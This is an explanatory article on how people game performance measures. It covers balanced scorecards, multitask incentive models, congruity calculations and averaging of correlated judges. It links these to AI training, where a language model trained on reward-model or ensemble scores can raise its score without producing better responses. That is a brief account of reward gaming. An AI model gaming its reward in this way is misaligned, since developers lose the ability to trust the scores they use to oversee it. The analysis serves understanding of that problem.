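# Multiple measures and gaming: balanced scorecards, composite scores and AI rewards

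## The balanced scorecard and the case for measuring more than one thing

A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and non-financial measures, usually 15 to 20 in four groups, that an organisation chooses to reflect its strategy. A measure here is any recorded number that someone uses to judge performance, such as a branch's profit or a customer satisfaction score. Robert Kaplan, a professor at Harvard Business School, and David Norton introduced the balanced scorecard in 1992, and many companies, public bodies and charities have since adopted it.

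People judged by one number can often raise it without doing what it stands for. This old problem, usually called gaming, explains much of the scorecard's appeal, since adding more measures looks like an obvious remedy. AI developers face much the same problem when they train models to earn a high automatic score, and like companies, they often respond by adding more scores. Whether this works depends a good deal on what happens when all the measures miss the same thing.

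### Neglected work and false scores

When a factory pays by the piece, workers speed up and quality slips, because pieces are easy to count but workmanship takes time to judge. If the factory then secures quality through inspection, workers may still run shared machines too hard and skimp on upkeep, because upkeep earns them nothing. This example comes from *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which gave economists their standard account of the multitask problem, in which people who earn more for doing only some of their tasks well neglect the others.

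Their model is simple enough to state. A worker (the "agent") decides how much effort to put into each task; call the whole list of efforts t. The effort costs the worker C(t) and brings the employer (the "principal") a benefit B(t). The employer has to go by a list of measures, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the part that effort produces and ε is noise. The wage is a fixed sum plus a rate of pay, α, on each measure. The worker therefore picks the efforts that maximise

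α·μ(t) − C(t)

and B(t), the thing the employer cares about, appears nowhere in that expression. It affects the worker's choice only so far as the measures and their pay rates happen to track it. For much of the article Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a higher rate on one task always draws some attention away from the others.

One result is that a flat wage can be the best contract available, even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for a bonus on any other task that competes for the same hours. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test results had similarly argued that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill what the tests cover. Employers can also divide the jobs, so that one worker does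 the easily measured tasks for strong incentives and a colleague does the rest. Adding measures is thus one of several responses. The scorecard fits poorly with the advice to divide jobs, as Griffith and Neely (2008) point out in *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*, because one team typically has to attend to everything at once.

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students in her geography classes answers to the state's basic skills tests, hoping to improve her own performance rating. They use the case to illustrate what testing can do to teaching, but it differs from drilling. Drilling basic skills at the expense of everything else is effort distortion. It moves real effort from unrewarded work to rewarded work, and the pupils at least learn the basic skills. Handing out the answers was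 manipulation, because it raised the score without producing anything of value.

A single bonus scheme can encourage both effort distortion and gaming. Griffith and Neely studied a large distributor of heating and plumbing products that based staff bonuses on each branch's profit until August 2002. Senior managers worried that staff were putting too little effort into customer loyalty and relationships with suppliers, which is effort distortion. Branch managers also had reason to game the measure in ways that would earn the firm nothing. They could shift the timing of capital spending around the bonus, and they could compete with neighbouring branches for the same customer, because the firm credited the profit to whichever branch made the sale.

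Adding a measure affects the two problems differently. If a firm starts to pay managers for customer loyalty as well as profit, they should put some effort back into loyalty. But the loyalty score won't stop a manager from delaying a purchase until the bonus has been paid. Only a measure that gets worse when the purchase is delayed would help with that. Each new measure also adds a record that someone could manipulate.

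### From General Electric to the scorecard

The idea of judging a business by several measures is much older than the scorecard. In the 1950s a staff group at General Electric recommended eight measures for assessing the company's decentralised business units. Profitability was the only financial measure. The other seven were market share, productivity, product leadership, public responsibility, personnel development, employee attitudes, and the balance between short-range and long-range objectives. Kaplan (2010), in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, traces the scorecard's roots to this list.

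The list did little for General Electric. Courts later convicted several of its units of price-fixing, and the managers claimed that pressure from headquarters for short-term profit had led them to compromise long-term objectives and their public responsibilities, both of which were on the list of eight. According to Kaplan, the company never built the list into how it managed and rewarded its business units, so the episode is weak evidence about whether eight measures can curb gaming. It does show that writing a measure down changes little if the rewards stay the same.

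Peter Drucker, the management writer, made a similar case for breadth in *The Practice of Management* (1954). He wanted every manager, down to the production foreman, to have clear objectives derived from those of the business, and argued that results depend on balancing efforts across several areas. This became "management by objectives". Kaplan judged that it mostly turned into a bureaucratic exercise run by human resources departments, with local targets that rarely had much to do with strategy.

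V. F. Ridgway gave an early warning in a 1956 article, which James R. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, has summarised. Ridgway began with single measures. A public employment agency judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held quick interviews and made very few placements. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and as the month ran out they picked easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

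Ridgway saw problems with using several measures too. Without stated weights, each person has to judge whether a gain in one area is worth the loss in another, and can respond to pressure on one measure by putting less effort into the others. A composite score (one number or grade calculated from several measures by a stated rule) removes some of that freedom, because the loss shows up in the total. But Ridgway reports that when the US Air Force used a composite score, the results included tension, lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. These cases show that each way of measuring can do harm, but not how often it does, or whether those organisations would have done better with fewer measures.

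For several decades the warning had little to apply to, since most companies still managed by budgets and financial results. That changed when Japanese manufacturers overtook Western ones on quality in the 1970s and 1980s, and some writers blamed the West's fixation on short-term profit. Some firms began to track defects, delivery times and staff attendance alongside the accounts. One of them, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices, gave Kaplan and Norton both a model and a reason for caution. Its vice-president for quality, Arthur Schneiderman, told their research group in 1990 that every quality measure on the company's scorecard had improved dramatically, but that the share price had fallen by nearly 70 per cent in three years.

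Kaplan thinks part of the problem was probably that nothing on the scorecard tied better manufacturing to what customers valued or bought. This could have happened without anyone at Analog gaming the measures. Defects really did fall, but the measures together still gave a poor picture of how the business was doing.

### Four groups of measures and a cockpit

Kaplan and Norton kept financial results at the top and added three groups of measures that should drive them. The financial group covers how the company looks to its shareholders. The customer group covers how it looks to its customers, through measures such as satisfaction and retention. Internal process measures, such as defect rates and cycle times, track the work the company has to do well to please shareholders and customers. The learning and growth group covers the company's ability to keep improving, including its employees'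 skills.

The groups are supposed to form a chain. In Kaplan's example from service businesses, training improves service quality, better service satisfies customers more, satisfied customers stay loyal, and loyal customers bring in more revenue at better margins. If the chain holds, a manager who watches training and service quality sees early signs of profits that will take a year or two to arrive, and can then use the financial measures to check that the chain is working. Kaplan concedes that the links are uncertain and that some winners of the US government's Baldrige Award for quality still ran into financial trouble.

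The 1992 article compared the scorecard to "the dials in an airplane cockpit", which give a pilot complex information at a glance. Kaplan later used the same comparison to answer the economist Michael Jensen, who had objected that the scorecard "gives no score" and so leaves managers with no principled way to make decisions. Kaplan described a plane few people would want to fly in, with a single cockpit instrument that shows a weighted average of arrival time, fuel, altitude and distance from other aircraft.

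Kaplan's cockpit example is a strong argument for having more information, but it is less helpful on gaming. The pilot wants the same safe, on-time arrival as the passengers, and so has no reason to want a false altimeter reading, whereas a branch manager may gain a lot from an inflated satisfaction score. Kaplan concedes Jensen's point that a company that bases bonuses on measured performance must either use one measure or put weights on several. Weighting several measures combines them into a composite score, so Ridgway's worries about composite scores apply.

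### How many organisations use one

Published adoption figures, several of which Griffith and Neely list, range from 26 to 81 per cent, and much of the gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked. The 81 per cent is from Gates's 1999 survey of 113 "leading" American, European and Asian companies, and it includes any "strategic performance measurement system". Rigby's 2001 survey of 214 North American firms asked about the balanced scorecard by name and found 44 per cent. Speckbacher and colleagues found 26 per cent in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in 2003.

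Marr (2005), in *Business performance measurement*, wrote to the chief executives and finance chiefs of the 5,000 largest US companies and received 780 usable replies. About 35 per cent of those used a scorecard as their main method, but only 14 per cent relied on it alone. Firms that take measurement seriously may well be likelier to reply, so scorecard use across all the companies could be lower. Of the firms with a formal method of measuring performance, 54 per cent drew diagrams of the causal links between their measures, and only about half said they tested the links.

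It is also unclear what the firms meant when they said they used a balanced scorecard. Speckbacher and colleagues distinguished scorecards that merely add non-financial measures, those that also link the measures by cause and effect, and full versions that add action plans and tie the measures to incentives. Albertsen and Lueg (2014) note that Kaplan and Norton reserved the name for systems with a link to incentives, but Marr (2021), in *Balanced Scorecard*, observes that the term has become a synonym for almost any system of performance measurement. Jonen (2020), in *Ende BSC, Ab- oder Lobgesang*, gives further reasons for the disagreement: the surveys cover firms of different sizes, response rates are low or missing, and some surveys identify a scorecard by a single indicator.

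Use may have fallen since those surveys. Bain & Company's *Management Tools and Trends 2023* (2023), a survey of over 1,000 executives and managers, describes a general decline in the use of named management tools since the 1990s.

Executive pay data give more recent figures on how companies combine measures, whether or not they call the result a balanced scorecard. *What Companies Reward*, a report by Hodgson and Jones for the business research group The Conference Board, finds that just over half of large US listed companies used both financial and non-financial measures in their annual executive bonuses in 2025. Financial measures typically carried 70 to 75 per cent of the weight. The number of measures reported also depends on which kinds are counted. The pay consultancy FW Cook (2025) finds that two or three financial measures are the norm and more than three are uncommon. In *Short-Term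 Incentive Metrics*, Harrington and Reilly (2026) count measures of every kind in chief executives' bonus plans, and find that plans with six or more became about 26 per cent more common, in relative terms, between 2018 and 2025.

Harrington and Reilly also found that plans with four or more measures tended to pay out more, with no consistent improvement in shareholder returns. They note that this is a correlation. Boards that badly want to keep a chief executive may choose many measures so that they always pay some of the bonus.

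### How an added measure might curb gaming

Adding a measure could help in three ways. The simplest is by covering a neglected task. If a factory that pays by the piece also starts paying for machine upkeep, the workers have a reason to oil the machines. This remedies effort distortion, but the employer must know which task is being neglected and be able to measure it. The new payment may also draw workers' attention away from whatever remains unmeasured, which is why economists have worked out formal conditions under which an added measure helps.

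Averaging several measures can also reduce noise. A satisfaction score depends partly on which customers replied, and a supervisor's rating partly on the supervisor's mood. If n measures of the same thing have independent errors, each with variance σ², the error in their average has variance σ²/n, so averaging four measures halves the typical error. Noise matters for gaming because anyone who hunts for high scores will tend to find the places where the scoring is too generous. A quirk in one measure out of four counts for only a quarter as much in the average. But if all four measures overrate the same thing, the average overrates it just as much.

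An added measure might also expose manipulation of another. If the students in Greenville had sat a second test under outside supervision, excellent marks on the first and poor marks on the second would have exposed the teacher. The second test only has to be hard to falsify in the same way; it need not be better or tied to pay. But somebody must compare the two results, because adding them into a composite score hides the discrepancy.

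Using several measures doesn't help when none of them penalises a particular way of raising scores without raising value. Adding more makes such a shared blind spot less likely only if the new measures cover something the existing ones don't.

### Terms from AI training

The same problem arises in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. People cannot grade every response a model produces during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on examples in which people picked the better of two responses. The reward model takes in a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like it. The language model is rewarded for raising that number, much as a worker is rewarded for raising a performance measure.

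Developers use the score in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Over many rounds, this can greatly change the language model towards producing whatever scores well. The other way is to have the language model write K responses to one request and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model unchanged. With a larger K, the highest score tends to be higher, whether or not the response deserves it.

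An ensemble is several reward models or AI judges whose scores the developer combines into one, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. The developer mostly hopes that their errors will cancel. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer gives the correct dose. A grader marks a response against the criteria, and a rule turns the marks into a single reward. A rubric is more like a balanced scorecard than an ensemble is, because each criterion is there to stop the model from neglecting something.

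## What incentive theory says about adding a measure

Economists have a model for calculating how much an added measure helps. *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) uses it to study the multitask problem, in which workers neglect whatever earns them least. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) applies it to scorecards. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and it applies as easily to a manager who falsifies records as to one who neglects customers.

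### How closely measures can steer effort

A worker divides effort among several tasks. Call the list of efforts a. Its value to the employer is

V = d′a

where d lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth, and d′a means each effort times its worth, added up. The employer can't pay for V directly, because nobody could prove its size to a court. This already costs something. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on anything other than the employer's real objective will generally fail to bring out ideal effort, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk.

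The employer pays on a list of measures instead:

P = Y′a + ε

The table Y has one column for each measure, listing how far a unit of effort on each task moves that measure. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, ε is noise and the wage is a fixed sum plus a rate of pay on each measure. The list of these rates, or weights, is s. Effort costs the worker a′a/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. Each extra unit of effort on a task is therefore harder than the last, but work on one task doesn't make the others harder.

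A worker who doesn't mind risk adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. This gives

a = Ys

so the worker supplies a mixture of the columns of Y, in the proportions that the weights set. The ideal effort, which makes V minus the cost as large as possible, is a = d. The employer would therefore like Ys to equal d. If no weights achieve this, the best available are

s = (Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d

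In this formula, Y′d shows how strongly each measure responds to valuable effort, and Y′Y is a table showing how much the measures respond to the same efforts. The −1 means dividing by that table, which stops the employer from paying twice for the same effort.

Congruity is the surplus these weights produce, as a share of the surplus from ideal effort:

congruity = d′Y(Y′Y)⁻¹Y′d / d′d

Congruity runs from 0 to 1. Geometrically, the efforts the employer can induce with one measure all lie on a line. With two measures that point in different directions, they lie on a plane, and each further measure adds a dimension only if it isn't a linear combination of the earlier ones. The best weights give the point nearest to d, and congruity is the squared cosine of the angle between that point and d. At the best weights it also equals d′a/d′d, which is the quickest way to calculate it.

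### A branch manager who can falsify records

Suppose a branch manager can do three things: sell, serve customers, and falsify the branch's records. Selling and service are each worth 1 per unit to the firm and falsifying is worth nothing, so d = (1, 1, 0). Ideal effort is one unit of selling and one of service. It creates value of 2 at a cost of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1, leaving a surplus of 1.

The firm starts with a sales score from the branch's own records. A unit of selling and a unit of falsifying each raise the score by 1, so the score's column is (1, 0, 1). With a single measure y, the best weight is d′y/y′y, here 1/2. The manager responds with efforts of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The value is 0.5 and the cost is 0.25, so the surplus is 0.25. The ideal surplus is 1, so congruity is also 0.25.

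Now the firm adds a customer survey, run by an outside company, that only real service can raise: (0, 1, 0). The survey and the sales score have no task in common, so the firm can set each weight separately. It keeps a weight of 0.5 on the sales score and puts 1 on the survey. Efforts become (0.5, 1, 0.5) and congruity rises to 1.5/2 = 0.75. With the survey, the manager no longer neglects service but still falsifies exactly as much as before.

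Suppose that instead of the survey the firm adds a service log, which branch staff fill in. The manager can falsify the log in the same stroke as the sales records, so its column is (0, 1, 1). The two measures now overlap, and the best weights have to solve two equations together:

2s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₁ + 2s₂ = 1

Both weights are 1/3. The manager earns 1/3 for a unit of selling, 1/3 for a unit of service and 2/3 for a unit of falsifying, because a false entry raises both scores. The manager's efforts are therefore (0.33, 0.33, 0.67). Congruity is only 0.33, and the manager falsifies more than under the sales score alone.

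Adding more measures of this kind does not change congruity. Both columns share a blind spot, because in each one the response to falsifying equals the sum of the responses to selling and service. Any further measure with that property lies in the same plane. The firm could add an activity index of (1, 1, 2), or ten such indices, and congruity would stay at 0.33.

An audit that detects falsifying, with the column (0, 0, 1), lets the firm induce efforts outside the plane. With weights s₁ on sales, s₂ on the log and s₃ on the audit, the manager's efforts are (s₁, s₂, s₁ + s₂ + s₃). The firm gets (1, 1, 0), and so a congruity of 1, by setting the first two weights at 1 and the audit's at −2. The negative weight cancels what a false entry earns on the other two scores.

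| Measures used for pay | Best weights | Selling | Service | Falsifying | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sales score, customer survey | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sales score, service log | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Sales score, audit | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sales score, service log, audit | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

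The value of a measure depends heavily on which others the firm already has. The service log raises congruity by just 0.08 when added to the sales score alone, but by 0.5 when added to the sales score and the audit. The log contains information about service, but the firm can make little use of it until something else discourages false entries.

These figures are optimistic, since they assume the firm knows how far falsifying moves each score and has cut its weights accordingly. Suppose the firm wrongly believes that only real work can raise the sales score and the log. It would put a weight of 1 on each, and the manager would respond with (1, 1, 2), which creates a value of 2 at a cost of 3. The surplus is −1, and the firm bears the loss because it has to pay the manager enough to make the job worth taking. The same mistake with the sales score alone would give a surplus of 0. Adding the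 log therefore helps slightly if the firm knows the scores can be falsified, but makes things worse if it doesn't. Adding the independent survey instead would raise even a mistaken firm's surplus from 0 to 0.5.

Congruity also depends on how easy falsifying is. In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) shows that the usual index assumes all efforts are equally hard for the manager, and he generalises it to cases where they aren't. If a given amount of falsifying is only a quarter as hard as the same amount of selling, the sales score's congruity drops from 0.25 to 0.1, which makes the same score a worse basis for pay.

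### When a balanced scorecard is enough

Kaplan and Norton wanted the scorecard to let managers see whether improving one area had made another worse. Budde formalizes this idea by defining a set of measures as balanced if any change in effort that moves one measure also moves at least one other measure or V.

The sales score and the service log fail this test. If the manager sells one unit more, serves one unit less and falsifies one unit more, the value to the firm doesn't change. The service log doesn't change either, because the false entries make up for the missing service. But the sales score rises by 2, and nothing offsets the increase.

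Budde's main result is that a balanced scorecard can induce ideal effort through a weighted sum of its measures. If no change in effort can move one measure alone, some combination of the measures must reproduce V, and the employer can pay on that combination. Budde also defines a second condition, minimality, under which no measure's response to effort can be derived from the others' responses. In a scorecard that is both balanced and minimal, every measure gets some weight.

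Budde states the main result for any balanced set, but the set must also be minimal. Two copies of the sales score pass the balance test, since nothing can change one without changing the other, but their congruity is still 0.25. The sales score and the service log also pass once the firm adds the activity index, because the index is their sum. A redundant measure can thus make a scorecard look balanced while the manager keeps falsifying as before.

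The result also assumes that the worker doesn't mind risk and that the employer can write every measure into the contract. The second assumption is hard to meet with a scorecard. Budde cites a study, quoted by Kaplan and Norton, in which companies that used scorecards for pay had particular trouble quantifying customer measures and measures of learning and growth. If a scorecard is balanced and minimal, leaving out even one measure makes ideal effort unattainable. In the branch example, congruity falls from 1 to 0.33 if the firm can't use its audit in the contract.

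Even if the assumptions hold, the result that a balanced scorecard prevents gaming is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition of balance already comes close to saying that no gaming is possible. The proof gives no reason to think that 15 or 20 measures in four groups would meet the definition. Budde thinks it realistic to assume that a scorecard has fewer measures than there are things the worker can do. Such a scorecard can still be balanced, but only if its measures happen to combine into V.

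### Noise, and measures that deserve no weight

Most people dislike a wage that depends on luck, and an employer has to pay them extra to accept one. In the standard formula this extra pay is rσ²s²/2 for a measure with weight s, where σ² is the variance of its noise and r is the strength of the worker's dislike of risk. For a single measure y, Budde's earlier note splits the outcome into three parts:

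surplus = ideal surplus × congruity × precision

Precision here is 1/(1 + rσ²/y′y), which is 1 without noise and falls towards 0 as noise grows. A measure with perfect congruity and a precision of 0.4 is worth less than one with a congruity of 0.5 and a precision of 0.9.

With several measures, the best weights become

s = (Y′Y + rΣ)⁻¹Y′d

where Σ is the table of the noise variances and covariances. This is a special case of a formula in Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, which also allows workers to find different tasks easy. Suppose the branch's audit is noisy, so that rσ² = 1 for the audit and 0 for the other measures. The firm cuts the audit's weight from −2 to −0.5, to avoid punishing the manager too much for bad luck. It also halves the weights on sales and the log. The manager goes back to half a unit of falsifying, and the surplus is 0.5. This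 is better than the 0.33 without any audit, but only half of what a perfect audit would achieve.

When measures are noisy, how good a measure looks doesn't determine how much it should count. In *Balancing Performance Measures*, Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) find that the best contract trades congruity against risk, so a measure that becomes more sensitive to the worker's effort doesn't necessarily deserve more weight.

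Thiele also works out how many measures an employer needs. With at least as many independent measures as tasks, the employer can always get effort in the ideal proportions. Fewer are enough in some cases, for instance if one measure already matches V. If falsifying counts as a task, as it does in the branch example, every new method of falsifying raises the number of measures needed to guarantee those proportions. But according to *Aggregating Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2009), the ideal proportions are worth aiming for only if the weights that produce them also make the evaluation as precise as possible, which would be a coincidence in practice. Aiming for the ideal amount of effort as well as the ideal proportions is best only if the measures are free of noise or the worker doesn't mind risk.

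The number of tasks also limits how far an employer can compress the results. Yoo shows in *Sufficient Aggregation of Performance Measures* that a summary keeps all the statistical information only if it has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks. A composite score has only one dimension, but it may still be a good basis for pay because Budde's result requires only a single well-weighted sum.

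In Feltham and Xie's framework, an added measure has no value if its best weight is zero. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best weight is zero if moving from the effort the existing measures already induce to the ideal effort would leave the new measure unchanged.

With only the sales score in place, the gap is (1, 1, 0) − (0.5, 0, 0.5) = (0.5, 1, −0.5). The customer survey scores 1 and passes easily. The service log gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A sloppier log that responded twice as strongly to falsifying as to service, (0, 1, 2), would get 1 − 1 = 0, so the firm should ignore it, even though it is the only measure that reflects service. If it responded three times as strongly, the result would be negative, and the firm would do best to pay the manager slightly less for a high service score.

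A duplicate of an existing measure always scores zero on this check. But if workers dislike risk and the duplicate's errors are independent of the original's, giving it some weight can still help, because averaging the two measures reduces noise.

### Weighted sums and minimum levels

So far the employer has combined the measures in a weighted sum. Kaplan and Norton warned that this can pay a large bonus to a manager who does very well on a few objectives and falls short on the rest. They proposed paying a bonus only if the manager reaches a minimum level on every critical measure.

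Budde finds no support for the worry when the scorecard is balanced and the weights are right. Managers then gain nothing from lopsided effort, so a manager could earn a large bonus despite poor results only by luck. He advises firms that see distorted effort to check their measures and their formula before they turn to minimum levels.

The case for minimum levels is stronger when the employer doesn't know which tasks a worker finds easy. Suppose the branch has accurate measures of both selling and service, and that, as Holmstrom and Milgrom often assume, the burden on the manager depends on total effort. If this manager finds selling even slightly easier, paying on an equally weighted sum of the two scores leads to selling and no service at all. Minimum levels on both scores prevent this. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) discusses a related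 result by MacDonald and Marx (2001) for tasks that either succeed or fail. The more the employer needs both tasks to succeed together, the more the best contract rewards success in both.

Requiring a minimum level on each measure doesn't fix a blind spot that the measures share. In the earlier example of the sales score and the falsifiable service log, now without noise, the firm might pay a bonus if each score reaches 1. An honest manager would do one unit of selling and one of service, at an effort cost of 1. But the lowest-cost way to reach both levels is (0.33, 0.33, 0.67), at an effort cost of 0.33. The best weighted sum induced these same efforts. One of Budde's proofs shows that this holds generally, because a target set on a combination of measures can only induce efforts that a sum of the measures could already induce. Changing the rule of combination can at most pick a different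 point in the same plane.

A minimum level also makes the manager's pay jump when the score reaches it, which encourages another kind of gaming. If the bonus starts at a score of 1, a manager expecting 0.9 could take a gamble that moves the score up or down by 0.2 with equal odds. The expected score stays the same, but the chance of a bonus rises from zero to a half. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) use this kind of manipulation to justify assuming a weighted sum. They draw on earlier work showing that workers who can freely add or remove risk can game any contract that isn't linear. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in 1987 that a contract with just two wage levels can be nearly perfect if the employer knows everything about the worker and the technology, but quite poor if the employer is slightly wrong.

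Setting a minimum level for each measure is useful when each one is hard to fake and a worker might drop a task entirely. Adding the scores together is safer if they are noisy or the manager can gamble with them.

### Leaving part of the reward to judgement

Kaplan and Norton's other suggestion was to discuss the scorecard results with the manager and let a superior decide part of the reward. The superior could then consider information that couldn't be proved in court, such as an auditor's suspicions, but could also refuse to pay that part of the reward.

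Budde therefore treats a subjective bonus as a promise between people who expect to keep working together. The employer keeps the promise only if the future benefit of good relations is worth more than the money saved by breaking it once. An employer who discounts the future heavily can credibly promise only a small bonus.

In his numerical example, there are two tasks and two measures, but only one measure can go into the contract. A contract on that measure alone achieves 90 per cent of the ideal surplus. To induce ideal effort by judgement alone, the employer would have to promise a bonus of 1, which covers the worker's whole cost of effort. That promise is credible only if the employer's discount rate is at most 10 per cent per period. If the employer keeps the formal contract and uses judgement only for what the contract misses, the bonus needed falls to 0.1, and the promise is credible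 at discount rates of up to 100 per cent.

In this example, the subjective part gives a slightly negative weight to the measure already in the contract, because the contract alone draws too much effort to one task. A superior who looks only at the leftover measure would need to promise 0.125 instead of 0.1. Judgement therefore works best when it corrects the whole formula.

Earlier work had suggested that good formal measures might undermine subjective bonuses. An employer who can fall back on a decent formal contract loses less by breaking a promise to pay a bonus, so the worker has less reason to believe the promise. But in Budde's model, the employer is never worse off with more congruent formal measures, because a better contract also leaves less for the promise to cover.

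For most of this analysis, though, Budde assumes that the superior sees the worker's effect on every measure without error, which he calls an optimistic scenario. The superior also has no information beyond the scorecard. In the branch example, a superior who sees only the sales score and the service log can't reward honesty, however much discretion the firm allows. Judgement curbs falsifying only if the superior has another source of information about the branch, which is in effect one more measure.

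### Keeping the weights secret

Another way to stop people from concentrating on whatever pays best is to keep them from knowing what that is. Jeremy Bentham recommended in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to learn all of it. Some public ratings of hospitals have also begun with criteria the hospitals didn't know.

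Ederer and colleagues work out when secrecy helps the employer. In their model, the employer wants two tasks done, and the worker finds one of them easier, but only the worker knows which. The harder task takes λ times as much effort as the easier one, and the worker cares only about total effort.

Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both types of worker to do both tasks in this setting. If both tasks pay the same, every worker does only the one they find easy. If the employer offers two contracts, each with higher pay for a different task, workers choose the one that pays more for the task they already find easy. A contract that pays extra for service, to encourage people who dislike service, is even more attractive to people who like it.

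Under the secret scheme, the employer in effect tosses a coin. One task will earn β per point and the other only kβ, where k is less than 1, and the worker finds out which is which after doing the work. A worker who dislikes risk then has a reason to hedge. If both efforts are positive, the gap between effort on the easy task and effort on the hard one is

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

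The gap shrinks as the worker's dislike of risk, r, grows and as the two possible pay schemes become more different. Take a worker who finds one task 20 per cent harder than the other (λ = 1.2), with β = 1 and k = 0, so that only one of the tasks will count. If r = 4, the worker's effort is about 0.23 on the easy task and 0.19 on the hard one. If the employer had announced a weight of 0.5 on each task, the efforts would have been 0.5 and 0. But if r is below about 0.4, the worker gains too little from hedging and does only the easy task under the secret scheme too.

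Secrecy has a price, since the employer must compensate the worker for the added risk. It can beat published weights only if three conditions hold:

- The employer doesn't know which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker dislikes risk enough to hedge.
- The employer's need for balanced effort is stronger than the worker's preference for one task.

If any of these fails, some published contract does better. Secrecy is certain to do better than any published contract when the employer cares enough about balance and one of three other conditions holds: the worker's preference between the tasks is very weak, the worker is very averse to risk and the measures are precise, or the measurement errors are either tiny or almost perfectly correlated. In those extreme cases, the employer does nearly as well as if it knew the worker's preference. The employer can also choose the weights after seeing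 the scores. The worker then balances effort even more, because a neglected task is more likely to be the one that counts.

In this model, gaming means lopsided effort, so the results don't carry over to falsified records. A false entry that lifts both the sales score and the service log helps the branch manager whichever one counts, so the manager has no reason to falsify less when the weights are secret. Ederer and colleagues mention US law schools, which game a well-known ranking with published weights. Some schools have cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some have created jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures. Secret weights would make each trick less certain to raise a school's rank, but a school that can afford several tricks could still hedge by using all of them.

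### Choosing a different manager

Some goals are much harder to measure than others, and Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) doubt that paying executives more for the hard-to-measure ones is the answer. Their model, in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, has a manager who splits a fixed resource, such as money or time, between profits and "impact", which could mean environmental work, scientific innovation or brand strength. The manager privately knows how productive each use would be and how much it would raise its measure. The quality of a measure is the correlation between that productivity and the effect on the measure.

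Strong incentives get the manager to act on this private knowledge, which is what the firm wants. But the manager responds to measured productivity, so if the impact measure is poor, putting more weight on it moves money to projects that score well, whether or not they do any good. Chaigneau and colleagues call this "hit the target, miss the point". The firm therefore puts more weight on profits, and the manager then neglects impact.

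They propose hiring a manager who cares more about impact than the firm does. The manager's own preference makes up for the tilt in pay, so the firm can reward profits even more strongly. Chaigneau and Sahuguet, an earlier paper with the same basic model, provides formulas for calculating this. In this example, the correlation is 0.9 for profits and 0.1 for impact, and the model's other constants (the volatilities and the costs of departing from a default split) are set to 1.

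If the manager shares the firm's preferences, the best weights are about 0.32 on profits and 0.18 on impact. If the firm raised the weight on impact to match the weight on profits, the gain from incentive pay would fall by about 23 per cent. If it instead hired a manager whose preferred split gives impact an extra 20 per cent of the resource, the best weights would be 0.35 on profits and 0.15 on impact, and the gain would rise by about 9 per cent.

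Hiring a biased manager has no advantage if the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't, if both measures are pure noise, or if both show output perfectly. The remedy also depends on whether the firm can tell what a candidate cares about. In an extension of the model, managers can signal their preferences, for instance through charitable donations, and may exaggerate or play down how much they differ from other managers.

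In Chaigneau and colleagues' model, a firm that takes wider goals seriously might still give financial measures most of the weight in annual bonuses and pursue the wider goals through the people it appoints. Financial measures do dominate annual bonuses at large US companies, and critics often see this as proof that talk of wider goals is empty, but the weights alone can't show whether that is true of any given firm.

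## What averaging does when scores share errors

A firm that adds a customer survey to a sales score is measuring something new. It can also average several scores of the same thing, such as five supervisors' ratings of one employee or five reward models' scores for one chatbot response. A judge here can be a person, a reward model or a language model that a developer asks to mark responses (an AI judge). Averaging works well when the judges' errors are independent. But judges who learned from the same examples, or who work from the same records (as with the branch's sales score and service log), tend to make some of the same mistakes.

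### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose J judges score responses, and judge j gives a response of true quality q the score q + eⱼ. Each judge's error averages zero across responses and has variance σ². Any two judges' errors have correlation ρ.

The variance of the judges' average error is the average of all J² entries in the table of their variances and covariances. J of the entries are variances, each σ², and the other J(J − 1) are covariances, each ρσ². So

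Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If ρ is positive, we can split each error into two parts, eⱼ = c + uⱼ. The shared error c is the same for every judge on a given response, and uⱼ is peculiar to judge j. The average of five copies of c is just c, so averaging doesn't touch it. The uⱼ are too high for some judges and too low for others, so they partly cancel. The shared part has variance ρσ² and the peculiar part (1 − ρ)σ², which gives the same formula in another form:

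Var(mean error) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

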